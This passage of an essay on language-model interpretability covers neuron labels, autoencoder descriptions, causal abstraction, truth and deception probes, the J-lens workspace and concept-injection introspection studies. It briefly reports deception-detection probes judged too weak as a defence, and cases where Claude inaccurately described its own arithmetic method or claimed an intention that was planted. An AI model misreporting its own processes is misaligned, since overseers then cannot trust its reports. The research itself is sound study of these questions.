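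But it is hard to say which concept the neuron represents. It can't be the concept of the evangelist, because the neuron does the same for a piece of software, and nobody would infer anything about one from the other. It might be the concept of the name John, which the two share, or the neuron might represent no concept and just promote one token. Testing the model in French could help decide between these last two. If the neuron also promotes "Jean" when the model answers in French, it is tracking the name and not just the English spelling.

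The views described earlier imply different readings of this result. Someone who thinks a concept is a state with a job can accept that the neuron represents something about the coming text, as BERT's states represent grammatical number. A follower of conceptual role semantics would look elsewhere for the concept of the evangelist, in whatever connects him to the Gospel, to Greek and to the first century. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts fits this second view, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which have to do with something related to the fact.

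### Labels are guesses

Nothing in a network is labelled "John" or "Golden Gate Bridge", so researchers, or more often now a language model they use, look at texts that strongly activate a unit and write a description that fits. The description is a hypothesis about a numerical pattern, and it can fit the examples and still be wrong.

Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Titanic. An automated tool had attributed unrelated functions to it, but many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. The neuron also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the right label also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on such choices, such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one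 concept or two.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard statistics, they found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons.

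The best defence is to test a description by using it to make predictions. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also use a description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that passes this second test must have captured something about the neuron. But the first test is fairly easy, and "computer security and the Bible" might pass it as a description of the John neuron while missing what the neuron does.

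Two descriptions of a unit may predict its activity equally well on every text anyone has tried but differ on others, much as addition and Kripke's deviant operation agree on every sum a person has done so far. More tests can rule out particular rivals, but any description still relies on human vocabulary, which may have no word for what the unit tracks.

### Describing a vector in sentences

A newer method describes a model's vectors in English instead of using a list of units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of networks for three Claude models, all of which also accept images. The first network turns one of the model's vectors, **h**, into a few paragraphs of English. The second rebuilds the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance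 between **h** and the rebuilt vector.

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The describing network initially produces nonsense because it has never received such a vector as input, so the researchers first trained it on summaries of the text that had led to each vector. After that, the rebuilt vectors usually accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals. The main training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

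The second network could rebuild the vectors accurately even if the descriptions were misleading, since the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The second network still rebuilt the vectors nearly as well, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

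They also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. The description of the model's vector at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits, a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's own vector. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model's next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

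That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the description must have captured something about the reward that the model used in choosing its answer.

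Individual statements are much less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual statements.

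These errors make sense given the method. The describing network is itself a capable language model and can fill in plausible details. If a wrong description leads to nearly the right vector, training does little to remove it. So when a description uses a concept, it may be hard to tell whether the concept was in the vector or came from the describing network.

### Reading almost any algorithm into almost any network

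Probes, labels and descriptions can all add something that isn't in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions, which were meant to settle what the network uses, can do the same if researchers place no limits on how they describe its vectors.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Suppose a network is given two pairs of items and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, does the same for the right pair, and compares the results. For "apple, apple, pear, plum", the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no.

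To test whether the network works this way, researchers look for a part of its vector that records whether the left pair matches. They replace that part with the same part from another input, such as "fig, lime, kiwi, kiwi", where the left pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to yes. The share of these swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

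The part in question needn't be a set of neurons, because researchers first translate the vector into new coordinates, then swap some of those and translate back. They usually allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible translation and proved that any algorithm for the task then fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs have different vectors at every layer, that every answer can be reached from every layer, that the set of possible inputs is countable, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

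The proof works because a translation can be as complicated as a lookup table. Every input has its own vector, so the swapped coordinates identify which inputs went into the swap. The translation back can then map those coordinates to whichever vector makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the translation itself contains the algorithm.

The experiments show that this also happens in practice. One used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the recipient accordingly. With a flexible translation, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random parameters, even though these untrained models can't do the task by this algorithm or any other.

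Two descriptions can also fit a much simpler system equally well. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with the same four-item task. One circuit records whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. A second records whether the left pair matches and works out the final answer directly from all four items. No part of the second circuit is devoted to the right pair, but its two recorded values always determine whether that pair matches. For example, if the left pair matches and the answer is no, the right pair can't match. One can therefore redescribe the second circuit, without losing anything, as one that has a variable for the right pair.

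Whether the second circuit "has the concept" of whether the right pair matches therefore depends on which variables one treats as basic. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm and a network can agree under every corresponding intervention, yet this agreement does not determine where in the network each variable is.

### Which readings to rule out

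An old argument in philosophy has the same form. If we allow any mapping between physical and computational states, a rock can count as running any program. Most philosophers responded by restricting the mappings rather than concluding that computers don't compute. Researchers have proposed several restrictions for networks.

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear translations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these fitted well only as the model learned the task, which is what one would hope. But some representations may not be linear, as the onion example suggests, and linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them connect causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable researchers were looking for. In one case, the subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs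 don't agree in gender.

A better restriction is that a translation must work on cases unlike those used to find it. The test has to be demanding, since Sutter and colleagues' translations worked on new sentences with familiar names but mostly failed on names they hadn't been fitted to. Geiger and colleagues likewise think prediction and generalisation are the best way to approach questions about which mappings to allow. Researchers can also run the same analysis on a random network and discount whatever they find there. Méloux and colleagues would go further and treat every explanation as a statistical hypothesis, comparing it with explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

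Much of the earlier evidence does well by these standards. Neel Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's record of a square by adding a vector, with no complicated translation, and the network then predicted correctly even for boards that no game could produce. A lookup table fitted to ordinary games would have had no entries for such boards.

These restrictions exclude the absurd readings but still leave more than one. A short list with an entry for birds and a long one with entries for owls and finches can both yield good predictions, as can the two descriptions of the four-item circuit. There may therefore be no fact about exactly how many concepts the model has, even though it is a matter of fact whether a given unit responds to owls and affects what the model writes about them. The same is probably true of people.

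Researchers can choose the unit that suits their question. Studying neurons requires no extra training, a sparse autoencoder can pick out a pattern shared across many neurons, and a manifold shows how the items in a family relate to one another. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components. Lindsey attributed the change mainly to the urgency of finding and explaining misbehaviour in current models, not to a discovery that such components don't exist.

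## Whether a model knows what its representations encode

However we count a model's concepts, having the concept of a month is different from knowing that April follows March. On the traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. Bertrand Russell used a stopped clock to show why true belief is not enough. Someone who looks at the clock when it is right has a true belief about the time, but only by luck. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that even a belief held on good grounds can be true only by luck, and so not be knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about what else knowledge requires.

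A language model fits this account badly. A base model's beliefs are hard to identify because it predicts what a text's author would write, whether or not it is true. Its grounds are also hard to identify because it has no record of which texts it learned a fact from.

### Four conditions and the order of the months

People who disagree about what models know often have different conditions in mind:

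- The model encodes the information.
- The model uses it.
- The model can report it.
- The model has grounds for it.

The order of the months meets the first condition, since even a small text-only model places the months on a circle. Interventions by Joshua Engels and colleagues are evidence that it also meets the second.

It also seems to meet the third, because any current chatbot can say which month follows March. But that answer is about the calendar, and doesn't show that the model can report anything about the circle. A model that says it represents the months in a circle may only be repeating what it has read about language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one. People can know the order of the months without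 being able to say how their brains store it, so knowing the order can't require this kind of self-knowledge.

Whether the model has grounds depends on the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Learning the order of the months from text is very reliable, because the order is a convention and nearly everyone who writes about it gets it right. Internalists require thinkers to have access to their reasons, though few adults remember how they learned the months. A model can cite a calendar if asked, but the citation may be unrelated to why it gave its answer.

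The months are an easy case. On other subjects, a system can give correct answers by a method that would fail on other data. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its data. Much like a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, it was right about those pictures by luck.

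### Standards for belief

Knowledge is usually thought to require belief, so researchers have looked for internal states of models that could count as beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for such states in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The states should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer. They should be coherent, so that a model that treats "Paris is in France" as true treats "Paris is not in France" as false. They should be uniform, meaning that the same kind of state marks truth in geography and in medicine. The model should also use them to produce its output.

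Early attempts to find such states failed on coherence. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann showed that two well-known kinds of truth probe, which are trained to tell true statements from false ones, often did badly on statements with "not" added.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found that the vectors vary along two relevant directions. One tracks whether a statement is true, while the other tracks truth in plain statements but reverses in negated ones. In simplified form, the coordinates along the two directions are:

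| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on plain statements could use either direction or both, since each separates true plain statements from false ones equally well. If it adds the two coordinates, it gets 2 for true plain statements and −2 for false ones, but 0 for negated statements whether they are true or false, so it can't classify them. If it uses only the second direction, it gets every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement isolates the first direction, and Bürger and colleagues' probe, trained this way, classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

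So the probes failed on negation largely because of their training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by Yuntai Bao and colleagues, found that some models lack a consistent truth direction, but that more capable models tend to have one. In models that have one, probes trained on simple statements can also work on negated statements and questions. There is also evidence that models use a truth direction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made a model treat false statements as true by shifting its vectors along one.

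By 2025 researchers were also using similar probes to detect deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

Nearly all these probes are trained on statements that most people would judge correctly, so a "truth" direction might instead track what most people would write. Testing the probes on statements that are true but widely disbelieved would distinguish the two possibilities.

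Even a perfect truth probe might not show that a model has beliefs, since people's beliefs also guide what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have stable dispositions to act, as a system with beliefs, desires and intentions would. They find some support for such dispositions in experiments where models play strategic games, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to proceed without settling this. He proposes looking for "generalized" attitudes, which play roughly the role of beliefs or desires but need not meet every condition that human ones do. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of the propositions a system accepts, wants or considers likely. Talking about generalized attitudes seems sensible as long as nobody assumes that a model with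 generalized beliefs has everything else that comes with human belief.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding suggests that models have tacit knowledge in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour, though nobody wrote the rule down and it takes work to find. It falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France if it looks up that fact in a database and uses it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to a rule about pointy ears and to a rule about slitted pupils, even if it uses only one of them.

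Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. The network's internal states must have a meaningful description, some physical feature of those states must determine what they cause, and one common structure must explain all the behaviour that the rule covers. Budding argues that language models can meet all three conditions. Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a text-only model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then said that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had stored the tower's location separately for each way of asking about it, one edit should not have changed its answer about the walk.

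Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing one fact in a model often leaves the facts that depend on it unchanged, so Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The order of the months would make a good test. Suppose researchers altered whatever makes a model answer "April" when asked which month follows March, so that it answered "June" instead. If the model has tacit knowledge of the order, it should also answer that March comes right before June and recalculate the number of months from February to June. If only the answer to the edited question changes, the model probably had a separate habit for each question.

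### Finding what a model is ready to say

Tacit knowledge doesn't have to be reportable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the information a Claude model can put into words from the rest. People can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping, but, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out, they have no such access to the brain activity that controls their breathing. Global workspace theory, the neuroscientific theory behind the comparison, holds that information becomes accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

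The study's main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If researchers change a token's vector slightly at some layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors of that token and all later ones. For small changes, a matrix describes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**(final layer) / ∂**h**(layer *l*)

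Multiplying a vector by *J*ₗ and then by the model's output vectors gives a score for every token. A high score for "spider" means that, on average across contexts, the vector makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from the vector's effect in a single text.

Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, and researchers can exchange two concepts by swapping a vector's coordinates along the concepts' directions. In the simplest case, the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If a vector's coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap changes them to 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant" and leaves the rest of the vector the same.

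Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the model's representation of "spider" for that of "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

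Swapping the hidden step, "spider", took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the first swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

### How the reportable part differs from the rest

Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any time. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they found vectors for concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then repeated two kinds of swap, one when the model was about to name an item it had already chosen from a category, such as a sport, and the other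 on questions with a hidden step.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming the item: new item among the top five answers | Hidden step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |

For naming, the part of the concept vectors inside the J-space contained only 6% to 7% of their variation but was far more effective than the remainder. Most of the remainder's effect on the hidden-step questions also passed through the J-space. The remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

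Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Line lengths show the same separation. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and changing the number directions had no effect on where it broke the line. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. So the model can use a count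 without having it ready to report, and can make it reportable when asked. This is close to what Budding means by tacit knowledge, though the swaps don't show what structure does the counting.

Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. The model still did about as well on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero under the strongest version of the removal.

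Researchers tested whether the same swap works for different questions, using countries, months, animals and number words. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps succeeded most often for countries and least often for number words. The low success rate may be due to the lens, which has directions only for single tokens and can miss a concept that the model represents in some other way.

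### Doubts about the workspace

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are more cautious. They think the study gives strong evidence that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, but they are not yet convinced that these form a unified system. Different representations might become accessible through separate mechanisms and be largely unrelated. The lens would still find them all, because it picks out anything that tends to affect later words. For the same reason, it is less surprising that these directions influence many parts of the network.

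Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, repeated parts of the study on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model named. The multilingual results held up, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, which Nanda thinks could be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. The questions may have been so easy that the model went straight from clues about France to "Paris" without first identifying the country. Nanda is still persuaded that models have some form of working memory for intermediate results, and regards the J-lens as a rough way to read it.

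The lens also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs or from a question about whether they do. Chalmers's thought log would need to distinguish the two, because someone can know or believe only a complete proposition.

"Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness," in *The Intrinsic Perspective*, objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the interventions are evidence about access to information either way.

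### Planting a concept

The workspace experiments mostly concern what a model can say about the world. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can report on their own internal states. Asking them is not enough, because they could repeat descriptions of thinking from their training data. Lindsey therefore inserted a known concept into a model's internal state and checked whether the model's report matched it.

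Lindsey computed a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's vector after "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while the model processed the question and replied. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

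Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied that it detected nothing, adding that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Base models detected injections no more often than they raised false alarms.

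Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. This dependence must run through the network's internal processing, not through words the model has already written. In successful trials, the experiment supports all three requirements. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it is having the thought, but has only indirect evidence for this. To answer yes, the model must register more than an urge to say "dust", but it might register only that something is unusual.

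In a second experiment, which used a less artificial question, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier processing, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal state, but this led it to claim an intention that came from the researchers' injection.

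### Noticing without identifying

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large text-only models, with 821 concepts. Both models detected injections much more often than they identified the injected concept. The table gives the rates at each model's best layer, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Said it detected a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
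|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. The correct names may come from the injection itself, since adding the vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread. Qwen named far fewer concepts correctly when the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, which supports this explanation.

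Their controls also raise doubts about the detections. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a layer and strength where this was rare, the injections led it to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and to report that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so some real detection probably remains. Smaller models may not detect injections at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to answer yes to both "Did you detect an injected thought?" and "Can humans breathe underwater?", by almost exactly the same amount.

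Other results suggest that some models can detect more than they report. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, their middle layers had often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed that answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect injections that have already ended. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa used a small amount of extra training to get models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training. This shows that models can learn the task, but not that they already monitor themselves.

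Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that Claude can do more than notice that something is unusual. They injected J-lens directions only over the user's message, and Sonnet 4.5 still named the concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", the model said the word only where it had to name the thought. But a J-lens direction by definition makes a model more likely to say a particular word later. Saying the word at the right moment therefore shows that the information is available for report, but is weaker evidence that the model represents it as its own thought.

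### Which kinds of knowledge the evidence supports

There is a good case that a model has tacit knowledge wherever interventions show that one internal structure produces many related answers, and there is also good evidence that Claude can reason with and report some of what it encodes. I think it is reasonable to say that such a model knows that April follows March, because it reliably gives the right answer, can use that answer in further reasoning, and learned the order from sources that are nearly always right. An internalist will disagree, but would need to explain why people who have forgotten how they learned the months still know their order.

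That verdict doesn't apply to everything a model gets right. If its sources on a subject are often wrong, or if it can define a term but not apply it, a correct answer may be closer to a reading from the stopped clock. Millière and Buckner make the related point that models can succeed on tests by exploiting shallow regularities that happen to go with the right answers.

There is much less evidence that models know about their own representations. Claude Opus 4.1 missed or misidentified about four in five of the injected concepts even under the best conditions. Noticing an injected vector also doesn't show that a model knows how its own vectors are arranged. No experiment described here shows a model discovering by introspection that it represents the months as a circle.
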